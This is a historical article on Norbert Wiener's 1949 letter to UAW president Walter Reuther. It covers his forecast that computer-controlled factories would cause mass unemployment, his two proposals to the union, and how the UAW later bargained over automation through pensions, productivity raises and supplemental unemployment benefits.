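# Norbert Wiener's 1949 letter to Walter Reuther on automation and unemployment

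## Wiener, automatic control and his first approaches to labour

On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW). He warned that computer-controlled machinery would put large numbers of factory workers out of their jobs, and he offered the union his help. Wiener had helped to work out the theory behind the machines, and his warning was an early one. The letter circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history of automated machine tools, called it one of the most remarkable letters "in the annals of twentieth-century science".

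### From anti-aircraft guns to cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy. According to his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he took a bachelor's degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, studied under Bertrand Russell at Cambridge, and joined MIT in 1919. Much of his early mathematics dealt with chance and irregular motion, such as the jitter of particles suspended in a fluid. In the 1920s he began to treat electrical messages in the same statistical way.

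During the Second World War, this became weapons work. An anti-aircraft shell takes time to climb, so the gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would predict an aircraft's path from radar measurements and point the gun accordingly. The mathematics history site MacTutor notes that this meant modelling how pilots could be expected to fly. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the predictor "never worked very well", and Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman report in Technology and Society that it never saw combat. But they add that Wiener learned about feedback from Bigelow in 1941 and quickly came to see it as a universal principle.

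Feedback means measuring a machine's output and returning the measurement to the machine so that it can correct itself. A servomechanism is a control device that uses feedback to bring a shaft, valve or tool to a commanded position. Suppose a cutting tool has to stand 50 millimetres from a reference edge. Without feedback, a motor makes a fixed number of turns to drive the screw that moves the tool, then stops. If the screw is worn, or the metal pushes the tool back, the cut comes out wrong and the machine does not detect the error.

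With feedback, a sensor reads the tool's real position, say 49.2 millimetres. The controller subtracts that from the commanded 50, finds an error of 0.8, and runs the motor in the direction that shrinks the error. Then the sensor reads again, and the cycle goes on for as long as the machine runs. In the simplest design the motor's speed is proportional to the error. If *x* is the tool's position and *r* the commanded one, then $dx/dt = k(r - x)$, and the error dies away as $e^{-kt}$. With *k* at 2 per second, the gap of 0.8 millimetres falls to about 0.1 in one second. A worn screw now mostly changes how fast the gap closes. (There is a price. If the measurement arrives late and the correction is too strong, the tool overshoots, reverses and overshoots again.)

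Feedback control was not new in the 1940s. On a steam engine with a governor, two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve and slowing the engine down; the Open University uses it as a textbook case of feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth generalised the idea by arguing that one analysis of purposeful behaviour covered servomechanisms, animals and human intentions, a step that SFI Press' *The Birth of Cybernetics* treats as the founding move of the new field. Wiener called the field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and set it out in *Cybernetics* (1948), which he dedicated to Rosenblueth. He formed the name from the Greek for "steersman", partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest good feedback devices, as he explains in a passage that MIT Libraries (2011) quote.

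The important step for factory workers was putting a computer inside the control loop. A servomechanism holds a tool at the position a person has set, but the person still has to watch the work and decide on the next setting. In part of the introduction to *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener described a machine that would also do these tasks. Photoelectric cells and thermometers would feed readings to a high-speed computer, the computer would drive motors, and strain gauges would send back readings of what the motors had done. He thought an assembly line without human workers needed only the sort of engineering effort that wartime governments had put into radar. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, he wrote, and this one would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

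Factories were still a long way from that. Noble found that metalworking plants in the late 1940s confined automatic control to fixed, single-purpose machinery, with little electronics and almost no feedback. But industry was clearly moving in that direction. By October 1948 Ford's new Automation Department had approved about 500 devices, which the company expected to raise production by 20 per cent and eliminate a thousand jobs. Wiener also knew that others shared his idea. In November 1946 *Fortune* had published a proposal by two young Canadians, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, for a factory run by sensors, computers and servomotors, with no workers on the shop floor.

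### The refusal of 1947

Wiener had already publicly refused one request for technical help. An engineer working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised military research. Wiener's refusal appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. The magazine described the engineer's employer only as a great aircraft corporation; *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies it as Boeing.

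Wiener replied that the engineer could apply to the government, which owned the paper, but that he himself would not help. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist could no longer treat supplying information as innocent, because spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He added that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he would publish nothing in future that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also admitted that his protest was a formality, since the engineer could get the paper anyway with enough effort.

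The difficulty he admitted there was much worse with the automatic factory. For a time Wiener considered keeping his work on it secret. He recalled in his autobiography that he decided against this because the ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". He believed other people would rediscover them, perhaps with less thought for the social dangers. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he also wrote in 1947, he argued more harshly that suppression would only leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers.

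Within a single year, Wiener promised to withhold his work from the military and argued that nobody could withhold the work on automation. Triclot sees a near-contradiction between an inventor's personal responsibility and invention having become collective, and calls Wiener's way out of it fragile. Wiener's position does make practical sense, though. He had no one to whom he could usefully give a missile paper, but the workers who stood to lose by the automatic factory had their own organisations, and a warning might help them. He had also covered the textile strikes at Lawrence, Massachusetts, as a young journalist and, by his own account, came away sympathetic to the labour movement.

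### General Electric

In the letter to Reuther, Wiener wrote that "one of the leading industrial corporations" had recently asked his advice on whether to start making servomechanisms, and that he had refused unconditionally. He did not name the company, but Noble links it to General Electric (GE). According to Noble, Philip Alger of GE's Industrial Controls Department in Schenectady, New York, visited Wiener in the spring of 1949 to ask for advice on servomechanisms and to invite him to give a talk. Wiener declined. In May, Edward Lynch of GE's works at Lynn, Massachusetts, invited him to lecture to the control engineers there, and he declined again.

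Noble's note for these pages cites Wiener's correspondence in the MIT Archives. The date and subject both fit, and Alger's visit fits better than Lynch's invitation. GE's experience fits less well with the description of a company deciding whether to enter the field. GE had introduced an electronic control for copying machine tools in 1942, and after the war its engineer Lowell Holmes, inspired by the *Fortune* article, was trying to run machine tools from recorded instructions. Wiener may have described the request loosely. The identification is very probably right, but it rests on Noble's reading of the correspondence, not on the letter.

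Schenectady was short of work that summer because of a national recession, not computers. The local electrical workers' union called a meeting of jobless GE employees for 8 August, five days before Wiener wrote to Reuther. According to Electrical Union News (1949), the union was also collecting signatures for a state programme of public works and better unemployment benefits.

Wiener was willing to address managers, but he refused to share his expertise with a company in private. In the winter of 1949 he spoke to the Society for the Advancement of Management about the automatic factory and the social problems it would bring, and an executive of the office-machine maker Remington Rand supported him.

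### The union contacts before Reuther

According to Noble, GE's approach made Wiener consider silence again, but he saw that it would achieve nothing and turned to the unions. In his account, Wiener tried a research staffer he knew, then an official of the typographers' union, and wrote "in desperation" to Reuther when both attempts failed. Wiener's own writings, however, date the union contacts years earlier.

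The best evidence is the introduction to *Cybernetics*, because it predates the GE approach. Wiener dates the writing to 1947, and the book came out in 1948. He says he had already made contact with "one or two persons high up in the CIO", the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation to which the UAW belonged. In his autobiography, Wiener describes contacts with two men in "the middle forties", an "intellectual counselor" with little direct authority in his union and a high official of the typographers. The letter to Reuther also supports this, since Wiener mentions "repeated attempts" to reach the labour movement and a past failure, and adds that the unions' leadership had changed since then.

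Noble used Wiener's correspondence as well as the autobiography, so he may have known of further contacts in 1949, but he quotes nothing from them. It is also not certain that the pair in the autobiography are the "one or two persons" of 1947, since the main typographers' union belonged to the rival American Federation of Labor. Wiener's own words indicate that the company's request sent him back to union people who had not responded to his earlier approaches. He told Reuther as much when he wrote that the request had "brought to a head" a concern he already had.

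Wiener's first attempts came to nothing, although the CIO people gave him "a very intelligent and sympathetic hearing". Neither he nor they could carry the matter any further, and in his autobiography he describes "an absolute block" to passing his ideas on to the members. He put this down to the way unions chose their leaders. An official came straight from the workbench into a job full of wage disputes and shop-floor grievances, with no chance of a broader education. People who had such an education seldom wanted a union career, and the unions did not much want them either. English friends had told him the same about their own country.

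This is a professor's rather condescending view of trade unionists. An official in 1946 was dealing with a strike wave, while the danger Wiener described came from a kind of factory that nobody had yet built. Noble is kinder, and says only that the unionists were too absorbed in their immediate struggles. The official has less excuse in Adamson's version of the typographers' episode. In *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, Adamson writes that Wiener warned that machines would take over the printers' trade within a generation, which they did. But the page of the autobiography that Adamson quotes in support contains no such prediction.

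### Reuther and the UAW in the summer of 1949

By 1949 Wiener believed that the new union leaders had "transcended the point of view of the shop", and Reuther was the obvious one to approach. Born in 1907, he had trained as a toolmaker, one of the skilled trades that automatic machine tools threatened most directly. Early in the Second World War he promoted a plan for building military aircraft in car plants, which the industry opposed at first and the government later adopted, according to the Walter P. Reuther Library's *UAW President's Office*, a guide to his papers. In 1945–46 he led a 113-day strike at General Motors with the unusual demand that the company raise wages without raising its prices. He lost on prices, but the workers got 18 cents more an hour, according to a union timeline from MotorCities, and in March 1946 the UAW elected him president. The union was the largest in the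 CIO, with more than a million members according to its newspaper, the United Automobile Worker (1949). It had also begun to bargain over the gains from better machinery, and its 1948 contract with General Motors included a yearly raise tied to rising productivity. In July 1949 some 2,100 delegates met in Milwaukee and re-elected Reuther by a huge majority. Even *Reuther Controls UAW Convention But Delegates Uneasy at Trends* (Hall, 1949), a critical report in a Trotskyist weekly, called the convention his "greatest triumph". Time magazine described the auto workers as leading the whole CIO into a fourth round of wage demands. Reuther was in the middle of contract talks with Ford when Wiener sent his letter to Detroit a month later.

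## What the letter of August 1949 predicted and offered

The letter runs to about a thousand words. Wiener introduced himself as the author of *Cybernetics*, mentioned the company he had turned down, and then gave Reuther the technical advice he had refused to give the company. Noble (1995) prints the letter as an appendix to *Progress without People*. His text differs from the online one in a few small words, but the claims and dates are the same.

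### The machine

Wiener would have advised building "an inexpensive small scale, high speed computing machine". Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would feed it readings as numbers. The computer would output numbers, which other apparatus would convert into the motion of shafts. Sensors would then measure the shafts' actual positions and send them back to the computer. This last step is ordinary feedback, with the computer replacing the person who chose each new setting.

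The letter gives the car assembly line as its example but does not describe it. Wiener described it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the popular book he was then preparing, which he revised in 1954. He explained how a machine would drill one hole in a car frame. The frame arrives with a few metal lugs, machined smooth to serve as reference points, and with spots of paint to guide the tool. A photoelectric cell detects the paint, and a reading device turns its signal into digits. The computer calculates how far the drill has to travel and sends a number to a motor, which turns a shaft and moves the drill. A gauge measures how far the drill has gone, and the computer corrects any difference. Once the drill is close, it presses against the lug, firmly enough to fix its position but not hard enough to do damage, and then cuts. Wiener wanted the instruments to record the original state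 of the part and the result of every earlier step, so that the next operation could allow for a hole slightly out of place.

The lugs and the paint matter because without them the machine would have to recognise a car frame. Wiener thought engineers had already solved the problem of giving machines senses. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *AI panics*, argues that Wiener seriously underestimated how hard it is to recognise patterns, to control complex robots, and to combine the two.

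"Taping" was Wiener's word for programming, from the tape that held a machine's instructions. Factories already had automatic machines, such as the screw machine, which turned out screws in quantity with no mechanic guiding the cutter but was built only to make screws. Wiener's design put the sequence of operations on the tape, so the same computer, instruments and motors could drill frames with one tape and, with a different tool fitted, rivet them with another. For this reason, Wiener called the apparatus "extremely flexible" in the letter.

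It also made the apparatus cheap, because a manufacturer could mass-produce identical parts for many different factories. In the book, Wiener put the cost of the largest computers of the day at hundreds of thousands of dollars, much of it for designing each one afresh, and guessed that a smaller model, good enough to control a factory, would cost a few thousand. A highly skilled specialist would write the tape more or less once, and the factory would spread his pay over an enormous output. A corner garage, by contrast, does a different job on every car and would need a new tape nearly every time, so Wiener did not expect automatic machinery there or in the corner grocery.

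### The forecast

Wiener was surest about the technology. He told Reuther that the apparatus "will undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and attached no date or condition to this prediction.

Wiener wrote that the unemployment from such factories "can only be disastrous", but he limited this prediction to factories "in the hands of the present industrial set-up" and never said which other set-up would avoid disaster. This makes the prediction hard to test, because if no disaster came, a defender could say that unemployment insurance or public spending had changed the set-up. Wiener probably meant a more drastic change, though, since his proposals to Reuther concern who makes the machines and who gets the profits.

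Wiener then guessed that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition" in some ten to twenty years, which means between 1959 and 1969. He was presumably certain of the event and guessing only at the date. "Under any condition" seems to contradict the condition he had just set, but it probably means in peace as well as in war, because he turns to war in the same sentence. Wiener later wrote that he had already been convinced by 1940 that the automatic factory was on the horizon, and had told Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose computing machines had started him thinking about the subject.

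If the country had to replace workers called up for war, Wiener wrote, a concentrated engineering effort "might well lead to large scale industrial unemployment within two years". This is the shortest deadline in the letter, and it is stated with the most cautious verb. It applies only if a war takes so many workers that replacing them becomes urgent.

The argument as stated in the letter has a gap. While the workers are in the army, machines that do their old jobs put nobody out of work. The unemployment starts when the soldiers come home. Wiener handles this better in his book, where he imagines a war with a major power like Russia and compares the automatic factory with radar, which took about two years to reach the battlefield in effective form. He expects the factory to take hardly any longer. By the end of the war, engineers would know how to build such plants, the government would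 have surplus equipment to sell, and the automatic age would be in full swing "within less than five years". In the book, then, the two years are the time needed to develop the factory, and mass unemployment comes later.

Wiener does not say in the letter how many workers would lose their jobs, in which industries besides cars, or for how long. His phrase "critical situation" could mean mass unemployment, or the strikes and political trouble that the threat of it might cause. TIME's *Come the Revolution* reports a more definite estimate by a man named Gulick, that intelligent machines would replace some 7,500,000 workers in ten years, and faster in a national emergency. That figure covers all the workers replaced, including any who then find other jobs.

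### Competition with slaves

Wiener warned Reuther about the replacement of workers "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". He had explained the difference in *Cybernetics*, where he wrote that no American labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. But someone still had to drive the shovel, and factories with powered machinery still needed people to watch the work and decide what to do next. A machine that made routine decisions would take those jobs as well. Office jobs would also be at risk, because the computer could do most of a factory's accounts and much of its filing.

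The letter's economic argument is a single clause. Any labour that competes with slave labour, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical", has to accept the slave's conditions of work. A machine draws no wages, and its owner pays only to buy it and keep it running. Suppose it costs *K*, lasts *T* years, costs *m* a year to run and does the work of *n* people. Leaving interest aside, the employer then has no reason to pay any of those people more than

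$$\frac{K/T + m}{n}$$

a year. With invented figures of $20,000 for the machine, ten years of life, $1,000 a year in running costs and two workers replaced, the limit is $1,500 each. If nobody will or can work for that, the employer buys the machine.

This argument is sound for a single job, but extending it to mass unemployment requires several further assumptions, which Wiener does not state in the letter.

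One assumption is a floor under wages. Taken strictly, the slave-labour argument implies very low pay rather than unemployment, because a worker who accepts $1,500 keeps the job. Unemployment follows if a law, a union contract or the cost of staying alive stops wages from falling that far. Such floors existed in 1949, so this assumption is easy to accept.

The machine also has to be cheaper than human labour across much of industry, and firms have to be able to afford it. In *The Economics of Cybernation*, a Marxist analysis that quotes the slave-labour passage from Wiener's book, Mattick (1962) objects that what is technically feasible may not be economically feasible. Following the economist Simon Kuznets, he argues that industry adopts only part of the new technology available, mainly because capital and entrepreneurial ability are limited. Wiener would not have disagreed much with this,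 since he wrote in the book that the dates were largely economic matters, "on which I am not an expert".

Wiener's forecast depends much more on the assumption that displaced workers have nowhere else to go. "The key word of this statement is *competition*," he had written of the slave-labour argument in *Cybernetics*, and a worker who moves to a job the machines cannot do is no longer competing with them. By his own account, garages and small shops offered such jobs. His forecast holds only if these trades grow too slowly to absorb the people leaving the factories, and if lower prices do not raise factory sales enough for the factories to hire people back. A blog post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, makes this its main criticism, saying that Wiener seems not to have known about the "equilibrating influences" by which an economy adjusts. Even Mattick, a critic of the market,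 accepted that automation can coexist with full employment as long as production and markets keep expanding.

Those influences would not help in a case that one reader describes in a comment under *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, where machines are as capable as any person of average intelligence and cost less than the minimum wage to run. Wiener came close to describing this case in *Cybernetics*, where he wrote that once the second industrial revolution was complete, the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. But the machine in the letter follows a tape and finds its place by spots of paint. It could replace a driller or a riveter, but it is far from replacing the average person at everything. His strongest argument therefore applies to a much more capable machine than the one he expected in the 1960s.

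*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a modern version of the slave-labour argument, in which wages can fall below subsistence if AI systems multiply faster than factories and other physical capital, because each additional worker, human or artificial, then adds less to output. Wiener's mechanical slaves, however, were expensive physical capital. Industry had to build computers, motors and instruments to add more of them, so in 1949 machine labour was unlikely to grow much faster than capital.

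### The choices he gave Reuther

Wiener first asked Reuther to take the danger seriously enough to form a policy on it. He then suggested two very different policies and promised to back either one loyally, without payment.

The bolder proposal was for the union to "steal a march" on the corporations by taking part in producing the machines and securing the profits for "an organization dedicated to the benefit of labor". Wiener did not say where the union would find the money or the engineers, or how the organisation would share out its earnings. A bigger problem is that the profit from making control machines is separate from the profit from using them. If a union-backed firm sold a controller to Ford, the firm would profit from the sale, but Ford would keep the savings on wages. The scheme could give labour an income from automation and some say in how fast it spread, but it would not by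 itself save anyone's job.

The other policy was "complete suppression" of the ideas. This is surprising, because Wiener had argued in *Cybernetics* that suppression would only leave the field to the worst engineers. He also warned Reuther in the letter that these ideas were "very much in the air", and he thought the method so obvious that somebody would sooner or later urge it on the industrialists even if he kept silent. He did not explain in the letter how a union could suppress ideas that he could not, or mention that a union, unlike a mathematician, could at least bargain over what machinery came into a plant.

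If Reuther was not interested, Wiener expected to be in "a very difficult position". He did not want to help in "selling labor down the river", but staying aloof would leave the work to people less friendly to the unions. He would probably have to give his ideas to an employer with as liberal and honest a labour policy as he could find. He admitted, however, that he knew of no company both honest enough to be trusted with the invention and economically strong enough to keep control of it. He did not expect Reuther to take all this on his word, so he offered to send the relevant chapters of his book and to explain his technical and social ideas in more detail.

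### "The Machine Age" and the book of 1950

Wiener also wrote up the same case for a wider public that year, in *The Machine Age* (1949). The New York Times had invited him to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for another. In August the paper wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico, with the draft in his office at MIT, and he gave the project up. The essay stayed in the MIT archives until December 2012, when an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, came across it. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts this history and prints long extracts.

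The essay describes the same machine as the letter, with the same gauges, effectors and taping, and it again leads to a factory "substantially without employees". The word "substantially" is a sensible correction to the letter. Wiener also puts the slave-labour argument more plainly, writing that the machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until "he is not worth hiring at any price". As in the letter, the worst outcome is conditional. He expects a revolution "of unmitigated cruelty" if industry combines the new machines with the way it already values people. In the extracts that Markoff prints, Wiener gives no dates and is franker than in the letter about the economics, saying that nobody can state without more experience when a machine will be preferable to a worker. He also raises a worry that he left out of the letter, that machines that learn from experience gain some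 independence, and that every degree of it is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

The letter said *The Human Use of Human Beings* was due out in the spring, but it appeared in August 1950. The book gauges the scale of the disaster, which the letter did not. It predicts that the automatic machine will produce unemployment beside which the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke". The slump might ruin even the industries that had adopted the machines, although an individual industrialist could take a quick profit and get out first. Wiener thought the end of deadly dull, repetitive factory work could eventually give people leisure, but he feared the transition. A Brooklyn Daily Eagle report of 18 August 1950, reprinted by the blog Afflictor, quotes the first edition's estimate that the new tools would need "10 or 20 years" to come into their own.

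Wiener softened the tone of *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the 1954 edition. The historian Steve Heims, in his introduction to a later reprint, regrets the loss of the original's bluntness. Wiener had called the original a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". After two large meetings with business managers, he added to the new edition that many of them understood the social dangers and that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". He kept the prediction of a slump worse than the 1930s and the estimate of ten to twenty years, although four years had already passed.

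## Reuther's reply, the meeting and the union's response to automation

Reuther replied by telegram on 17 August 1949, four days after the date on Wiener's letter. He said he was "deeply interested", wanted to discuss the letter as soon as the union had finished its talks with Ford, and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. In the telegram, which Noble prints in full, Reuther did not choose between Wiener's two proposals or promise to form a policy of his own.

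### The Ford talks and the meeting

The main issue at Ford was pensions, for which the union campaigned under the slogan "Too Old To Work, Too Young To Die". At the end of September it won the first employer-paid pension plan in a mass-production industry. A worker who retired at 65 after thirty years' service would get $100 a month, including Social Security, the federal old-age pension. Ford paid only the difference, so its share would fall if Congress raised Social Security. The union later used the same design, a company payment on top of a public benefit, for laid-off workers.

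The settlement removed Reuther's reason for waiting, but it is unclear when or where he and Wiener met. Triclot writes that Wiener met union leaders and managers several times and exchanged letters with Reuther for a few years, but gives no date or place for a meeting between the two. The catalogue entry for the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists one folder of copies of their correspondence, dated 1949 to 1952. Wiener's later praise for Reuther and the people around him suggests he knew them personally.

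Reuther had little time to spare in those months. Chrysler refused to match the Ford pension on the union's terms, and its workers struck for 104 days in the first half of 1950. The union signed a five-year contract with General Motors on 23 May, and the Korean War began a month later.

### The joint council

According to Triclot, the two men considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change. This was much more modest than the proposals in Wiener's letter, which would have had the union manufacture control machines or try to suppress them. But it did address his complaint that union officials could not look far ahead, since scientists could have told them about a machine years before it reached the shop floor, in time to bargain over it.

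The council never came into being. Triclot says only that it failed "for different reasons", but the Korean War was probably one of them, because it turned both men's attention to foreign policy. In July 1950 Reuther published a plan for the United States to spend $13 billion a year for a century on aid to other countries. Early in the war Wiener wrote to Reuther, in a letter that Noble quotes in part, that preparing for war would at least slow social progress at home and might reverse it. He wrote that some businessmen and military men saw a chance to "get rid once and for all of the labor unions" and of every limit on private profit. He thought this trend "may easily be turned into fascism".

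In 1949 Wiener had worried that a war would bring the automatic factory sooner. Now he feared that employers would use a war to destroy the unions, with or without new machines. If he was right, unions had more urgent needs than a council on technological change.

A council would also have had trouble finding scientists. Much of the research on computers and automatic control depended on military money, and Noble says the Department of Defense provided more than 90 per cent of research funding at MIT, Wiener's university. Wiener refused such work, but many of the colleagues who knew most about the coming machines accepted it. They would have had to advise a union on technology that the military was paying them to develop.

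At least seven years after his telegram to Wiener, Reuther told a conference on labour and science that he still hoped to "create some formal mechanism" for a closer relationship between the two. By then he also headed the Industrial Union Department of the AFL-CIO, which two rival labour federations had merged to form in 1955. He spoke at the start of a new year and a new Congress, so the address dates from January 1957 at the earliest.

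### Wiener's later view of unions and managers

Wiener did not blame Reuther for the failure. In his autobiography, he credited Reuther and his associates with the broad, statesmanlike view of unionism that he had missed in the officials he approached earlier. Accounts that describe his dealings with labour only as frustrating therefore fit the 1940s better than the years with Reuther. Still, his outreach never led to the coordinated planning he thought necessary, according to a paper quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. He and Reuther corresponded for three years and discussed a permanent organisation, so a commenter there undersells him by saying that all he did was write a few letters to two or three union officials.

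Wiener also kept speaking in public after the surviving correspondence ends. He lectured on the "next industrial revolution" in Cleveland in December 1952 and wrote about automatic factories for a St Louis newspaper in 1953 and 1954. His tone was more hopeful than in 1949. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described encouraging meetings with business managers and wrote that many of them accepted an obligation to use the machines to give people more leisure, and not merely for profit. Looking back, he thought society could have avoided mass unemployment, but only "by much thinking and not by waiting supinely" for it to arrive.

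Wiener's trust in managers had limits. In the epilogue to the autobiography, published two years later, he complained of "an age in which the profit motive is exalted", often to the exclusion of every other motive. He was writing about business as a patron of science, and he thought businesses could not wait fifty years for an idea to pay off.

By that time Wiener was recommending automatic factories to India. In a passage that Adamson quotes, he wrote that such a factory needs scientist-engineers and a small group of skilled maintenance workers, and that India could supply both "within a matter of decades". He plainly did not object to the machines themselves. But his recommendation was odd for a country with a vast number of unskilled workers, since these factories would employ hardly any of them, and he does not explain in the passage where they would find jobs.

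### Automation reaches the car plants

The equipment that car makers installed in the early 1950s was cruder than the machine Wiener had described to Reuther. In an engine plant, a transfer line carried each block automatically from one cutting station to the next, where fixed tools drilled or milled it. Switches and mechanical stops controlled the sequence. The lines generally had no computer or tape, so a big change to the engine could mean rebuilding the line. Even without computers, they eliminated a great many jobs.

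The UAW investigated automation early. In a report from the middle of the decade, it found that the car companies were competing to automate fastest, and it warned that one man would do at least the work of five. An automatic machining unit at Nash Motors matched this figure, cutting labour hours by 80 per cent. A Ford spokesman, however, put his company's saving in direct labour at 25 to 30 per cent, which means that about three workers did the work of four. The union's ratio was therefore true of the most heavily automated operations, but it greatly exaggerated the likely effect on a whole company.

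The union also published a pamphlet on automation, with drawings of metal men and a programme to counteract its effects. A copy went to Sinclair Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the socialist magazine *Dissent*, notes that the union's federation could not negotiate its most ambitious demands with an employer, so it needed Congress. The article adds that companies were hurrying to automate partly because the unions' success had made automation more attractive, since automatic equipment "does not strike, talk back to foremen, file grievances". A Texas oil executive hoped automation would end the extra pay his company owed for weekend work.

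In October 1955 Reuther testified at a congressional subcommittee's hearings on automation. He said that automation, if the country handled it properly, could make possible a four-day week, longer holidays and earlier retirement within a few years, and he did not ask Congress to slow it down. His main economic argument was that wages and public spending had to grow along with output, because if factories produced more while paying fewer people, nobody would be able to buy the extra goods. Reuther liked to illustrate this with a story about his visit to an automated Ford engine plant. A company man teased him that he would have trouble collecting union dues from the machines, and Reuther replied that the company would have trouble selling cars to them.

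Wiener had made a similar point in his book but had not expected the existing industrial system to cope. Reuther thought that collective bargaining and government policy could keep demand high enough.

### Supplemental unemployment benefits

The union's most original answer to layoffs came in June 1955. It had asked the car companies for a guaranteed annual wage, which would have obliged them to pay workers all year even when there was no work. Ford agreed to a smaller measure, supplemental unemployment benefits, which added to laid-off workers' state unemployment insurance. The company put five cents into a trust fund for every hour its employees worked. The fund brought a laid-off worker's income up to 65 per cent of normal take-home pay for the first four weeks, and to 60 per cent for up to 22 weeks after that. It paid each worker at most $25 a week.

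For a worker who normally took home $80 a week and received $35 a week in state unemployment benefit, the target for the first four weeks was $52 a week, so the fund paid $17. After that the target fell to $48 and the fund paid $13.

This was valuable to someone waiting out a model changeover or a short recession. It did much less for a worker whose job had gone for good, because the payments stopped after half a year at most. People who would have found work in the plant if the company had not automated it got nothing. The union had also hoped that having to pay for layoffs would discourage employers from making them. Under the Ford plan this pressure was weak, because the company's contribution depended on the hours its employees worked. A layoff reduced the contribution at first, and cost Ford more later only if the fund needed refilling.

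### What the union gave up

By this time the UAW had largely conceded decisions about machinery to management. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018) describes the GM contract of May 1950, known as the Treaty of Detroit, as an exchange in which the workers got good pay and record benefits and the union gave up trying to win more control over production decisions. The contract continued the yearly raise for rising productivity that GM had first granted in 1948. It also committed both sides to the principle that producing more with the same human effort was a sound economic and social objective.

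A yearly raise is a share of the gains for those who keep their jobs. Whether workers as a group come out ahead depends on how much labour the machines save. If they save a fraction *s* of the labour on each car, the number of cars stays the same and wages rise by a fraction *a*, then the total wage bill changes by a factor of

$$(1+a)(1-s)$$

The GM raise was worth roughly 2.5 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent over the five years of the contract. If automation saved 25 per cent of labour, the lower of the Ford spokesman's figures, the total wage bill would be 1.13 × 0.75, or about 0.85, of what it had been. The remaining workers would earn 13 per cent more, but the company would pay about 15 per cent less in wages. To keep the total from falling, the union would have needed a raise of one third, or the company would have had to make more cars. Reuther's policy therefore depended heavily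 on a growing market, which he could argue for in Washington but could not obtain from an employer.

Reuther had in effect turned down both of Wiener's proposals, which were that the UAW go into business making control machines or try to suppress them. The union instead let the companies build, own and install the equipment, and bargained for part of the proceeds. This was better than Wiener's plan in one respect, because bargaining gave the union a claim on what the car companies saved in wages. But it gave labour very little influence over how the machines worked and how fast they spread, whereas Wiener's scheme would have given it some.

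Critics to Reuther's left thought he had abandoned the workers. They accused him of refusing to support men who went on strike against automation in 1954 without the union's authorisation, and of telling them not to fight progress. Reuther also faced opposition inside the UAW. Local 600, the huge branch at Ford's River Rouge works, demanded a thirty-hour week at forty hours' pay, which he opposed. In 1951 the local sued Ford to stop it from moving work out of the Rouge to newer plants. The national union did not join the suit, and a federal court dismissed it in 1953.

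In *Progress without People*, Noble argues more broadly that union officials, along with politicians and intellectuals on the left, helped to subordinate workers at the point of production, where technology takes shape. In his view, most officials came to repeat the employers' message that nobody could resist new machinery and survive. He traces that message to the economist David Ricardo, who sympathised with the machine-breakers of the 1810s but held that workers might lose some of their jobs by accepting machinery and risked losing them all to more advanced competitors by refusing it. Noble thinks Ricardo's argument no longer holds once companies can move abroad, because "first the company retools, then it relocates".

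Ricardo's argument was also fairly weak in Detroit in 1950, though for a different reason. The UAW represented the workers at all the large American car makers, and there were very few imports, so a rule that slowed automation everywhere would not have let a rival take the market. The union probably had more power over machinery then than at any later time. But General Motors had not given way on its prices in the long strike of 1945–46, and it was unlikely to give up control of its factories more easily. Slower automation would also have meant more expensive cars and smaller raises, and members had good reason to want the pensions and the pay.

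The union did not think it had surrendered. *The Colorful Story of the UAW's First 20 Years*, its illustrated history, says the industry's greatest discovery in a generation was the workers' discovery of "their own value as people and as citizens", not the automated factory. This comes close to Wiener's protest against the inhuman use of human beings. But the union saw the proof of that value in what workers had won from their employers, and cared less about who controlled the machines.

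Other American unions fought automation much harder. Parker (2022) argues in *Adapt or Resist* that the range of occupations a union represents determines whether it accommodates automation or opposes it. The UAW's members included assemblers, machine operators, toolmakers and electricians. A transfer line threatened the operators but made work for the electricians who maintained it, so the union could accept it. The typographers, whom Wiener had tried to warn in the 1940s, nearly all depended on one trade. In New York they struck against the newspapers for 114 days in 1962–63, partly over automatic typesetting, and in 1974 they allowed the publishers to automate in return for lifetime job guarantees for the printers already on the payroll. The publishers did not have to replace those printers when they retired.

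## How the forecast compares with employment since 1949

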